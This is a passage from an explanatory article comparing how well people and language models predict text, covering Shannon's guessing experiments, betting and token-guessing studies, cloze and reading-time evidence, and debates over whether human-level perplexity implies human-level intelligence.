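In the example, someone who knows that usage is evenly divided would give each form a probability of 0.5 and match the perfect predictor. The human predictor level is therefore 3.33 for a person who expects everyone to write as she does and 2 for a person with better information. Real groups of readers differ in the same way, so the human side of the comparison could be at least four things: an average reader, a practised reader, the best of many readers, or the pooled predictions of a group.

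Average readers are the easiest to test but set a low standard. When people call AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, superhuman, they mean that it beats the best of a large population of players, who practised for years. One participant in the discussion objected that nobody has put comparable effort into predicting tokens. Most people have never seen a tokenizer's vocabulary, and few have had reason to learn whether a prediction they gave a 90% probability should have been given 99%.

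A few hours of practice made little difference to accuracy in the Redwood study, but that is far less practice than a career would provide. Another suggestion was to let people practise for days, measure the gain from each doubling of practice time, and extrapolate, but nobody in the discussion reported doing this. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people may beat medium-sized models of the time, such as GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones. Nobody has trained people this much, so the judgement is untested, but large models' advantage in factual knowledge makes it plausible.

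Using the best score among many players allows for differences in talent, but it also rewards luck. If 38 people each have a true accuracy of 30% and make 50 guesses, the highest score will typically be about 44%. A fair version would use one set of texts to pick the best players and another to score them.

Pooling can produce a predictor better than any of its members. If equal numbers of "that's" and "that is" writers average their probabilities, they give each form 0.5. The group then scores 1 bit, although every member scores 1.74, so the human predictor level and the entropy level coincide. More generally, the loss of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the members' losses, because the logarithm is concave. Pooling wouldn't improve top-1 accuracy in this example, though, since even a perfect predictor's first guess is right only half the time.

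The way researchers combine answers therefore affects what they can claim. To estimate human perplexity, Shlegeris and colleagues combined different people's answers by assuming that everyone has the same probabilities for the next token in a given context. The result, which they call human perplexity, is the perplexity of a composite predictor that may not resemble any participant.

The best way to test a claim that a model predicts better than people can is to compare the model with practised individuals on fresh text. A comparison with average readers shows only that the model beats people at something they have never tried to learn, and a pooled group has more knowledge than any one person.

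### Conscious guesses and the brain's predictions

Even a practised player's reported guesses may be worse than the brain's own predictions. A critic of the Redwood study argued that much of the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that its language areas probably predict upcoming words. The game doesn't measure those predictions directly, because a player has to read the screen, reason about what might follow, turn a feeling of likelihood into a number and click on it. The critic compared this to giving GPT-3 a camera and a robot body, making it play the same game without training, and concluding from its failure that it can't predict text.

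The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a person predicts the next piece of sensory data in the same sense that an AI predicts the next token. But a brain that predicts sights and sounds well isn't necessarily good at predicting which synonym a stranger will choose on a web page.

One participant replied that the same objection would apply to AlphaGo, which doesn't have to look at a board or pick up stones. Another compared language models to calculators. A calculator receives numbers directly and might lose to a child if it had to read the problem from a page. People still rely on calculators for arithmetic because they care about how good the answers are. By this standard, a model that predicts tokens better than people do is better at the task, even if its interface gives it an advantage.

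The critic answered that people care about arithmetic for its own sake, while next-token prediction is interesting mainly as a stand-in for skills such as reading, writing and mathematics. This seems right, so the calculator reply justifies only the claim that models beat people at the game, and not any conclusion about the brain's hidden predictions or about abilities outside the game.

The critic proposed inferring human perplexity from those other skills. Researchers would give people a wide range of language tasks, find the perplexity at which models get the same scores, and call that the human level. Since people were better than the models of the time at such tasks, the critic concluded that the brain probably predicts text at least as well as those models did. Others questioned this inference because people may do mathematics in ways that have little to do with predicting text. People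 may also be much better than a model at grasping what a writer is trying to say but much worse at guessing the exact words. Perplexity depends heavily on exact words, so a brain like that could do better on every practical task without containing anything that matches the model's perplexity.

The proposal also can't show whether human-level perplexity would indicate human-level ability. It defines human-level perplexity as the perplexity at which models match people on the chosen tasks, so a model that reached this level would match people on those tasks by definition.

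## How well people predict text

A person can't give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, as a language model does, so researchers infer people's probabilities from tasks such as guessing, betting, comparing two words or completing a sentence. Each method misses some of what people know or adds errors. This is one reason estimates of how well people predict text range from about 0.65 to more than 1.8 bits per character.

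### Guessing letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people predict text. The text used only 27 symbols, the letters and the space. A participant read the text so far and guessed the next symbol until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the participant guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for eight.

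Nobody states a probability in this game, but the guess numbers contain all the information in the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin who always makes the same guesses as the participant. Given only the list of numbers, someone could recover the passage by having the twin guess that many times at each position. The list therefore has the same entropy per symbol as the text. If q_i is the share of symbols that take i guesses, this entropy can't be higher than

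upper bound = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

because any pattern in the order of the numbers could only lower it. Shannon also proved a lower bound for an ideal predictor, who always guesses in order of true probability:

lower bound = Σ i (q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i

If the next symbol were always one of two equally likely letters, half the symbols would take one guess and half would take two, and both formulas would give 1 bit. In real text, the number of plausible letters varies from place to place. We can't tell how it varies from the shares of symbols that take one guess, two guesses and so on, so the two formulas give different bounds.

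Shannon's best-known figures come from 100 trials on a biography of Thomas Jefferson, in which the participant knew the preceding 100 letters. The participant guessed 80 of the letters on the first try, 7 on the second and 13 later. These counts give bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 bits per character. Shannon smoothed the counts before calculating the bounds and reported 0.6 and 1.3.

Neither bound is a person's loss. The upper bound is the loss of someone who uses the participant's guesses but always gives the first one a probability of 0.80, the second 0.07, and so on. Real readers know that some letters are easier to predict than others, which can lower their loss. Suppose there are always two options and a reader's first guess is right 80% of the time. If the reader is always 80% sure, the loss is 0.72 bits. If the reader is certain half of the time and 60% sure the other half, and both confidence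 levels are accurate, the loss is 0.49 bits. The lower bound holds only for an ideal predictor. Shannon knew that his participants weren't ideal, but rough calculations convinced him that the bound was loose enough to make up for this.

A computer program can play the same game, and its true loss is known. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Matt Mahoney tried this with a compression program on a text of about 731,000 characters. The game gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character, and the program's actual loss was 2.06, about five-eighths of the way from the lower bound to the upper. From such simulations, he argued that the entropy of English is below about 1.1 bits per character.

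Shannon's sample was also very small. With 100 trials, a share of 80% typically varies by 4 percentage points in either direction by chance alone. Teahan and Cleary (1996) quote an earlier critic who called the passage "much too short".

### Betting on letters

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets, so that players could show how sure they were. A player starts with a capital of 1 and divides it among the 27 symbols. The share on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the player loses the rest. If b_i is the share on the i-th correct symbol, the capital after n symbols is

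S_n = 27^n × b_1 × b_2 × … × b_n

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the player's loss in bits per character:

loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n

A player who spreads the money evenly keeps the same capital and has a loss of log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. One who always puts half the money on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by 13.5 each time and has a loss of 1 bit. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to one's probabilities, so an ideal player's loss approaches the entropy as the text gets longer. Shannon's bounds converge to the entropy only in degenerate cases.

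Twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters from the same biography of Jefferson. They could consult the whole book up to that point, and they took about five hours each. The average player had a loss of 1.59 bits per character and the best had 1.29. Pooling all 12 players' predictions gave 1.25.

The usual figure for human prediction is 1.34 bits per character, given in Tune's lecture slides, *Information Theory* (2013). It is calculated from the players' average capital, but it depends almost entirely on the best player's score, because capital grows exponentially in this game and the richest player ends up with nearly all the money. Averaging over 12 players divides that player's winnings by 12, which over 75 characters adds log₂ 12 ÷ 75, or 0.05 bits per character, to the player's loss of 1.29.

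Betting is the most direct of these measurements, because the player commits to a number for every symbol. But 75 characters is even less text than Shannon used, and people who bet too much on long shots will have a higher loss than their knowledge of English would predict. Even so, people were well ahead of machines. IBM's model scored 1.75 bits per character on a different text in 1992, and later in the 1990s Kontoyiannis was still asking why humans were so much better than machines at predicting text.

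### Larger groups of players

In 2019, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated Shannon's game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 172,954 observations, each the number of guesses a worker needed for one character of a news article. They discarded the worst half of the sessions, which lowered the estimate by about 0.2 bits, and extrapolated to unlimited context to get about 1.22 bits per character.

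This account of the study comes from *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which reports a similar experiment with 184 volunteers. They saw the first 70 characters of a sentence from one of five news articles and guessed what came next until they ran out of attempts, usually within about 40 characters. A prize draw rewarded them for completing sessions, whether or not they guessed well.

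Some of the volunteers weren't trying hard, and others told the researchers that they could look the sentences up. Lavreniuk and colleagues removed 30 suspicious sessions and then had to decide how many of the worst to discard:

| Worst sessions discarded | Upper bound, bits per character |
|---|---|
| none | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.38 |
| 65% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

They chose 65% and reported 1.20, so the close match with Ren's 1.22 for English is partly a result of that choice. Discarding people who press keys at random makes sense, but a session produced only about 25 observations, so the best sessions also include lucky players and easy sentences. For the same reason, 0.33 can't be anyone's real ability. The true level for volunteers who make an effort could be between about 1.2 and 1.8.

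Language models did better on the same sentences, which newspapers had published after the models' training data ended. Google's Gemma 3 models ranged from 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 with 27 billion. Unlike the models' figures, the human figure of 1.20 ignores changes in confidence. In Mahoney's simulation, the upper bound was 19% above the true loss. A similar correction would lower the human figure to about 1.0, close to the smallest Gemma's but still far above the largest's. The models also had to predict capitals and punctuation, which the players didn't.

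A model that predicts better than people can have a loss below the human lower bound of 0.60 without overfitting, because the bound holds only for an ideal predictor. Lavreniuk and colleagues suspect that the best models have overfitted to news, because the models' losses come close to this bound, but that doesn't follow. They also calculate the bound with Σ q_i log₂ i, which is simpler than Shannon's formula and gives lower values. Applied to Shannon's own counts, it gives 0.41 instead of 0.65.

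### Entropy estimates from language models

Any predictor's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, so researchers no longer need human players to estimate that entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the losses of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as the amount of preceding text increased. With 100 characters of context, the losses on web pages fell within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Losses on poetry were higher and seemed to level off.

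Shannon thought that the entropy per character levels off at around 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit a steady decline, in proportion to 1/√N for N characters, which would approach zero. The models' losses declined much more slowly, but Scheibner and colleagues can't rule out zero as the limit. The slow decline may occur because a long document gradually reveals its subject and style, after which the remaining uncertainty is constant. If so, they reason, the constant must be less than half a bit per character for some kinds of text.

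Part of the decline occurs because the models predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty. Repeated names and phrases would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't test that explanation. Scheibner and colleagues caution that the differences between genres may partly reflect the models' training data.

If the entropy of English keeps falling as context grows, there is no single value to compare people with. Shannon's participant had 100 letters of context, Cover and King's had most of a book, and the Ukrainian volunteers had part of a sentence.

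### The figures 12 and 0.7

Two much lower figures for people often appear in discussions of language models. Xiaoyu Shen's group extrapolated one of them, a perplexity of 12, from people's ratings of sentences. They used a cubic curve, which can bend sharply outside the range of its data.

Omohundro's comparison of the 12 with GPT-3's 20.5 also mixed two test sets. Shen's group used the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text, while GPT-3's score was for the Penn Treebank. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a smaller problem than the extrapolation because GPT-2 has similar perplexities on both (42.2 and 35.8).

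Both figures are per word. If words average 4.5 letters, as Shannon assumed, they average 5.5 characters with the space that follows. A perplexity of 12 is log₂ 12, or 3.58, bits per word, which is 0.65 bits per character. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 is 0.79 bits per character.

The figure of 0.7 bits per character comes from Gwern Branwen's writing on GPT-3. He told a reader who asked for the source that he had rounded down the published estimates. He cited Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, an extrapolated value of 0.8 from the physicist Peter Grassberger, and upper bounds as low as 1.3. He thought such studies underestimate how well people can predict text, because they give participants little training and use ordinary prose, which contains few riddles or puzzles that reward reasoning.

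Those are fair reasons to think that people could do better than 1.3 bits, but they don't justify an estimate of 0.7. Shannon's 0.6 is a bound on the entropy of text. *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* (Grassberger, 2002) measured 1.82 bits per character by running a compression algorithm on books, then extrapolated to infinitely long texts. It used no human players. Rounding human performance towards these values assumes that people are close to perfect predictors, which a measurement would have to establish.

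Converting the figures to the same units shows how far apart they are:

| Figure | Bits per character | Perplexity per word | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower bound | 0.60 | 10 | bound on the entropy |
| Shen's human level | 0.65 | 12 | ratings of sentences |
| Branwen's human level | 0.70 | 14 | judgement |
| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank | 0.79 | 20.5 | measured loss |
| Cover and King's best player | 1.29 | 137 | bets |
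| Shannon's upper bound | 1.30 | 142 | guesses |
| Cover and King's average player | 1.59 | 429 | bets |

The texts and their word lengths differ, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. But word perplexities measured from people's predictions are about ten times as high as the figures of 12 to 14. GPT-3 had not yet reached human level in 2020 if the low figures are right, but had far surpassed it if the measured ones are.

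OpenAI gave another low estimate of human perplexity, about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context. It cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues think the figure was an educated guess based on how the set was built. LAMBADA uses only final words that people can guess, so even if the figure is right, it wouldn't apply to ordinary text.

### Guessing tokens

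Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on the kind of text that language models use, split into the same units, called tokens. The texts were random pages from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2. In the first game, the player guessed the single most likely next token, saw the right answer, and moved on to the next token. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research and members of a Facebook group, paid $30 an hour.

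The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, so they were no better than the rest.

GPT-3's score was 49% when Redwood first published the study online in 2022. The revised paper of 2024 doesn't explain the increase. Part of it may come from excluding the 6.3% of questions whose answers players had no way to enter, such as a line break. But even if the first version had wrongly counted all of those questions as failures for GPT-3, excluding them would raise its score only to about 52%, so something else must have changed as well. The result of the comparison is the same with either score.

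Players had never studied GPT-2's vocabulary, so some of their errors came from not knowing where a token would end. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Unfamiliar tokens may therefore explain much of the gap, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. Memorised test pages are a less likely explanation, because three models trained on the Pile, a large text collection, were equally accurate on its training and validation text, to within 0.2 percentage points.

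Other studies found similar accuracy. Ariel Goldstein's group (2022) had 50 people predict each word of a podcast transcript, and their pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 study by Owens and others, eight people filled in missing words with 26% accuracy, though they could also see the text after the gap. The tasks and units differ too much for this agreement to mean much. Still, Goldstein's result suggests that web text and unfamiliar tokens don't fully explain why people predict worse than language models.

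### Comparing two tokens

To estimate human perplexity as well as accuracy, Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game, in which 54 people compared pairs of tokens. A player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next one, the real token and one that GPT-2-small had generated. The player then rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. Nineteen people finished a 40-question set and 11 finished an 80-question set, for a total of 1,640 comparisons.

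Write y for the real token and h(x) for the player's probability of any token x after the given text. A comparison of x with y gives the ratio r(x) = h(x)/h(y). If the player is 80% sure of y, for example, r(x) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The player's probabilities sum to 1, so adding up the ratios for the whole vocabulary gives

Σ r(x) = Σ h(x) / h(y) = 1/h(y)

This would reveal h(y) without anyone asking for it directly, but it would take about 50,000 questions per token. Importance sampling gets round this by choosing mostly the terms that are likely to matter and reweighting them to correct for the uneven choice. GPT-2-small generates x with probability g(x), so dividing each ratio by g(x) gives the right sum on average:

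1/h(y) = average of r(x)/g(x)

Multiplying both sides by g(y) makes the estimate steadier:

g(y)/h(y) = average of r(x) × g(y)/g(x)

If the player and GPT-2-small agree completely, every term on the right is 1. The logarithm of the left side is the amount by which the player's loss on this token exceeds GPT-2-small's. Averaging it over all the test items and adding GPT-2-small's known loss gives the human loss.

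Suppose the text is "She ordered a cup of", the real next token is "tea", and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Player's probability | GPT-2-small's probability | Ratio to "tea" | Reweighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The plain ratios add up to 2, so the player's probability for "tea" is 1/2. GPT-2-small generates "coffee" half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, so the reweighted ratios average 0.5. Since log₂ 0.5 is −1, the player's loss is 1 bit lower than GPT-2-small's. This matches their actual losses on "tea", which are 1 bit for the player and 2 bits for GPT-2-small.

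The method relies on players reporting their honest ratio, but the game gives them a reason to report something else. A player who knows that GPT-2-small generated one of the candidates can use that as a clue. In the example, GPT-2-small gives "coffee" a high probability, so "coffee" is more likely to be the generated word. A player who knew all the probabilities in the table would be 71% sure of "tea", instead of the 56% that the ratio of 0.5 to 0.4 implies. A player who thought GPT-2-small's predictions were perfect would have to answer 50% every time.

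Shlegeris and colleagues therefore weighted the score. If p is the player's probability that x is the real token, the reward is

g(x) log p if x is real, and g(y) log(1 − p) if y is real

From the player's point of view, the chance that x is real and y generated is proportional to h(x) g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y) g(x). Multiplying each chance by its reward gives

expected reward ∝ h(x) g(y) × g(x) log p + h(y) g(x) × g(y) log(1 − p)

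Both terms contain the factor g(x) g(y), which doesn't affect the best answer. The rest of the expression is largest when p = h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)). In the example, the best answer for "tea" goes back to 56%, and the player doesn't need to think about GPT-2-small.

People had a higher perplexity than the language models. The revised paper gives the human value only in a chart, but the first version described it as inconsistent with the range of 7 to 60 per token that Shannon's bounds imply. Matthew Barnett pointed out that later studies had found higher values than Shannon's. At 4.5 characters per token, the average player's loss in Cover and King's study corresponds to a perplexity of about 140.

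The method's estimate can be too high or too low. If a player gives a token a probability of 0.4 and GPT-2-small gives it 0.001, the token's reweighted ratio in the example would be 200, but it would come up only once in 1,000 draws. With roughly ten draws per text, the sample usually misses such tokens, so the estimate comes out too low. Shlegeris and colleagues tested the method on a very small model whose true loss they knew, and the error was up to 0.5 bits even with about 40 draws.

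The answer options can make people look worse at prediction than they are. Suppose GPT-2-small gives the real token a probability of 0.5 and generates a nonsense token to which it gave 0.001. The player may consider the nonsense token a million times less likely than the real one, but the lowest possible answer is 1%, which makes the reweighted ratio about 5 instead of almost 0. If nine other draws each contribute 1, the average rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the player's estimated loss rises by 0.64 bits. The researchers rounded the models' answers to the same 11 options, so the restriction applied to both people and models.

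They couldn't make a similar correction for poor calibration, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The test also had only 120 items, and loss varies greatly from one token to the next. Redoing the analysis with random halves of the players, or with only the 84 items whose answer was a whole word, gave the same ranking. The pair comparisons are therefore decent evidence that people's stated probabilities are poor, but weaker evidence about how well people could predict if they had a better way to answer.

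Fabien Roger, who ran the second game, later wrote that the original results were "slightly overstated". After making the checks on tokens and rounding that reviewers had asked for, he no longer thought it clear that GPT-2-small beats people. He remained confident that the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B, predict much better than people do. In the first version, the conclusion was that people were worse than a two-layer toy model. The revised abstract replaces the toy model with GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large.

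Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either token game since then. The closest recent work is the Ukrainian study, which used letters. Newer models would only widen the gap, so a repeat would be more useful if it improved the human side of the test by using whole words, more test items and players who had practised giving calibrated probabilities.

### Sentence completion and reading times

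Psychologists use a simpler method, the cloze task, to get probabilities from people. Many people each supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, and the share who give a word counts as its probability. This works well for common answers. But if none of 50 people gives the word that came next, its estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite, so calculating a perplexity requires further assumptions.

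*The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) compared such answers with the predictions of neural language models. The two corresponded closely, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. A larger study, *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), also found that models underestimate the probability of human responses, and concluded that models can't replace people in the task.

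This doesn't mean that people predict text better, because the studies score models on matching people's guesses, not on predicting what a writer wrote. People may also always give the word they think most likely, instead of giving each word as often as they expect it to appear. If everyone thinks "tea" has a 40% chance and "coffee" a 30% chance, all of them may say "tea". The cloze probability of "tea" would then be 100%, and a model that gave it the correct 40% would seem to underestimate it.

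Reading times are indirect evidence of predictions that people never report. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, so researchers can test which model's probabilities best explain where they slow down. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that in the last few years, models have become worse at explaining reading behaviour as they have improved at predicting words. If readers predicted as well as the best models do, better models should explain reading times better. Oh and Linzen argue that the decline happened because models now predict upcoming words much better than readers can, in part by remembering far more facts and training text.

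The reading-time evidence partly answers the objection that the brain might predict well even if players can't report its predictions. It is indirect, since a reading time isn't a probability, and the brain may use predictions in ways that don't affect reading speed. But it doesn't depend on unfamiliar tokens, answer buttons or calibration, and it supports the same conclusion as the games.

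## Does predicting text as well as people require human-level intelligence?

Before anyone had tested people and large language models on the same text, some researchers expected human-level prediction to arrive together with human-level AI. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in an online discussion where people would fall on the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. He worried that only a human or a human-level AI could predict internet text as well as a person does. If scaling continued, GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-6 would probably reach that point. Gwern Branwen restated the reasoning in the same discussion, roughly as follows:

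1. Human text draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world.
2. A predictor can match people's total score only if it has learned each of these about as well as people have.
3. So a model with human-level perplexity has roughly human-level intelligence.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. Someone who knows what a freezer does can better predict the next word in a story about ice cream, and a lot of writing depends on knowledge like this. Premise 2 is harder to defend because it infers separate abilities from a total score.

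### The last bits

Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, supported the second premise by describing what a network learns as its loss falls:

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing |
| about 5 | how often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | words, spelling and punctuation |
| below 3 | which words tend to appear together |
| about 2 | enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
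| 1 to 2 | how to write a few sentences that sound human |

The values are only illustrative, and come from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time.

Further abilities lower the loss by very little. In Branwen's example, a 73-character sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that knows nothing about names and pronouns, and guesses "he" or "she" at random, has a loss of 1 bit at that word. This averages 0.014 bits per character over the sentence, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Branwen estimates that errors that depend on distant text, such as describing a character as dead who was alive ten sentences earlier, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

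Branwen estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that models were more than 0.4 bits worse. He thought the gap consisted of everything the models still got wrong about causes, motives and arguments, so closing it would take the most intelligence. He compared this to human behavior. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare, difficult choices, where one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

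This is a good argument that a small loss can matter a great deal, but a weak one for premise 2, because the less an ability affects the total loss, the easier it is to match that total without it. Branwen's numbers are also hard to reconcile. If each kind of error added a ten-thousandth of a bit, it would take 4,000 kinds to fill a gap of 0.4 bits. Much of the gap probably comes from something more common, such as names, facts and word choice.

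Branwen was also skeptical at first. He found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from a few examples persuaded him that the approach would work in practice.

His strongest version of the thesis also requires a model to predict the next character as well as the reader could "for every string". Such a model would do as well as people on every passage that calls for reasoning, so premise 2 would be true almost by definition. But perplexity is an average, so matching people's perplexity doesn't show that a model matches them on every string.

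### Making up for weak reasoning

Suppose that 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 depend on reasoning. A person predicts those 20 much better than a model does, but the model is slightly better at the style, names and phrasing that determine the rest:

| | Number of tokens | Person's loss per token, in bits | Model's loss per token, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, names and phrasing | 980 | 5 | 4 |
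| Reasoning | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Average over the text | 1,000 | 4.92 | 4.04 |

The model has a perplexity of about 16, and the person has a perplexity of about 30. The model does 100 bits worse than the person on the reasoning tokens but 980 bits better on the others. Its perplexity would still be lower than the person's if it gave each correct reasoning token a probability of one in a trillion.

Branwen himself wrote that a model that had memorised enough quotations and sayings might predict very well and still fail completely at common sense. Another participant in the 2020 discussion suspected that GPT-3 was already much better than people at predicting common patterns that account for a lot of the entropy of text, but that people ignore because they learn little from them about anything they care about.

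A commenter on the later human experiments likewise distinguished the gist and mood of a text from details that hardly matter to a reader, such as the choice between equivalent words. An adult could be much better than GPT-3 at the gist and still have a higher perplexity.

The critic who believed that the brain predicts text well replied that a learner can't easily tell in advance which details will matter, so a brain with plenty of capacity should learn to predict everything it senses, much as a language model does. The commenter thought that human learning favours useful information even at a low level. The critic's point might explain why brains predict so much, but it doesn't show that they learn the fine details of strangers' prose as well as a network trained on billions of words of it. Premise 2 fails if even one predictor can match people's total while reasoning badly.

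### Models that passed people at prediction

Predicting text as well as people does not require human-level intelligence. Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict web text worse than models the size of GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which nobody would call human-level reasoners.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes human experts. Most of the tasks involve software. GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The argument's conclusion is therefore false for models of this kind, and if premise 1 is true, premise 2 must be false.

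Practised players might beat GPT-2-large, so one possible defence is that the experiments underrated people. But even practised players would probably not beat GPT-3, and Branwen himself wrote that GPT-3 had obviously not learned logic, causal reasoning and world knowledge to a human level.

Kokotajlo had said in 2020 that if GPT-3 was already superhuman at prediction, that would more or less refute his hypothesis. He said it would also make it more likely that GPT models were not fully general, and that even GPT-6 and GPT-7 would have massive blind spots. He would then expect human-level AI somewhat later.

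The first inference is right, but the second is weaker. If a model predicts text better than people but reasons poorly, the threshold is in the wrong place. Such a result is little evidence about what the same kind of model can learn at a much lower loss. Branwen went further, saying it would show that the idea behind pretraining was false, since developers couldn't lower the loss and expect the other abilities to follow. They couldn't rely on those abilities appearing once a model predicts as well as people, but the abilities might still appear at a lower loss.

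Branwen didn't think GPT-3 had reached human level. He rightly objected that the comparisons in circulation mixed test sets, but his own best guess, that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person, came from the same scattered figures. He used it to estimate how much more compute a model would need to match people, with this scaling formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. Halving the loss to 0.86 takes 2.2 million times as much compute. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible, and he also seems to have confused loss with perplexity. The human figures he cited are perplexities, and halving a perplexity lowers the loss by only 0.69 nats, to 1.04, which would take about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute by the same formula.

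Another participant converted GPT-3's loss to bits per character. At 4 characters per token, 1.73 nats per token is 0.62 bits per character, which is below the 0.7 that Branwen gave for people. The comparison proves little because the 0.7 was not measured on web text, but it shows how uncertain the claim was that GPT-3 was still far from predicting text as well as people.

### The entropy of text as the threshold

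The argument works better if the threshold is the entropy level, where the average excess loss is zero. Excess loss is never negative, so it must be zero in every context that occurs in the text. A model at this level therefore can't make up for poor predictions in some contexts with better predictions in others.

To extend the example, suppose that a perfect predictor would lose 3 bits on each ordinary token and 0.5 bits on each reasoning token. The excess losses over the 1,000 tokens are then:

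| | Person's excess, in bits | Model's excess, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Style, names and phrasing | 1,960 | 980 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 110 |
| Average per token | 1.97 | 1.09 |

The model can beat the person's total without reasoning well because the person has a large excess on ordinary tokens. The total alone would guarantee that the model reasons as well as the person only if the model's excess over the whole text were at most 10 bits, since all of it might fall on the reasoning tokens. That is 0.01 bits per token, or a perplexity less than 1% above the perfect predictor's. The person's own excess is far larger, even though the person reasons well.

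The argument still holds with this threshold, but it is much less useful. Nobody knows the entropy of text, so nobody can tell when a model has come within 0.01 bits of it. The guarantee covers only situations that occur in the text, so a perfect predictor of web pages might still do badly on a question unlike anything on the web, or at an activity people rarely write about. It would also reproduce a typical writer's mistakes if someone simply asked it to continue a text. A perfect predictor would need abilities no human has, so a model could become as intelligent as people long before reaching this threshold.

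### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky explained why predicting text can require more intelligence than its writers had. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "3599, 59, 61". The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that has read "3599" must factor it to know that "59" comes next. A computer can easily multiply primes with hundreds of digits, but no known practical method can factor the product.

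Hashes work in the same way. A hash is a code that a program can easily compute from a text but can't practically turn back into the text. It is easy for someone to post a hash followed by the original text, but predicting that text from the hash requires reversing the computation.

Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary cases. Scientists can write the results section of a paper without having been able to predict the results. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. Writers may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers for each token. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, and someone who can do that need not be as prone to error as they are.

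Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo". Saying the word takes no effort, but a predictor would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give it a probability of 20% in advance. He concluded that GPT models are trained on a task harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up solving it by thinking as humans do.

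A critic agreed that predicting text can demand more than human-level intelligence, but objected to comparing how hard a task is with how hard it is to be a person. People also face tasks they can't do perfectly, such as predicting the signals from their own eyes. A fair comparison requires a set level of performance for the predictor, and predicting web text well enough to get by might be easier than being human. The best possible loss is also a poor guide to what a real network with limited capacity will achieve.

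Defenders of the essay answered that it concerns the direction in which training pushes a model. A model with human-level ability can still lower its loss by becoming more capable. A later reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to the narrower claim that being human isn't enough to solve the task.

The narrower claim is enough for this question, because it shows that a model trained on human text need not be limited to the ability of the people who wrote it. It doesn't show that any particular model will learn to factor large numbers, because lists of primes are rare and contribute almost nothing to the average loss. The same reviewer thought that by 2024 the question was losing practical importance, since developers no longer trained models only to predict human text.

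### What intermediate levels show

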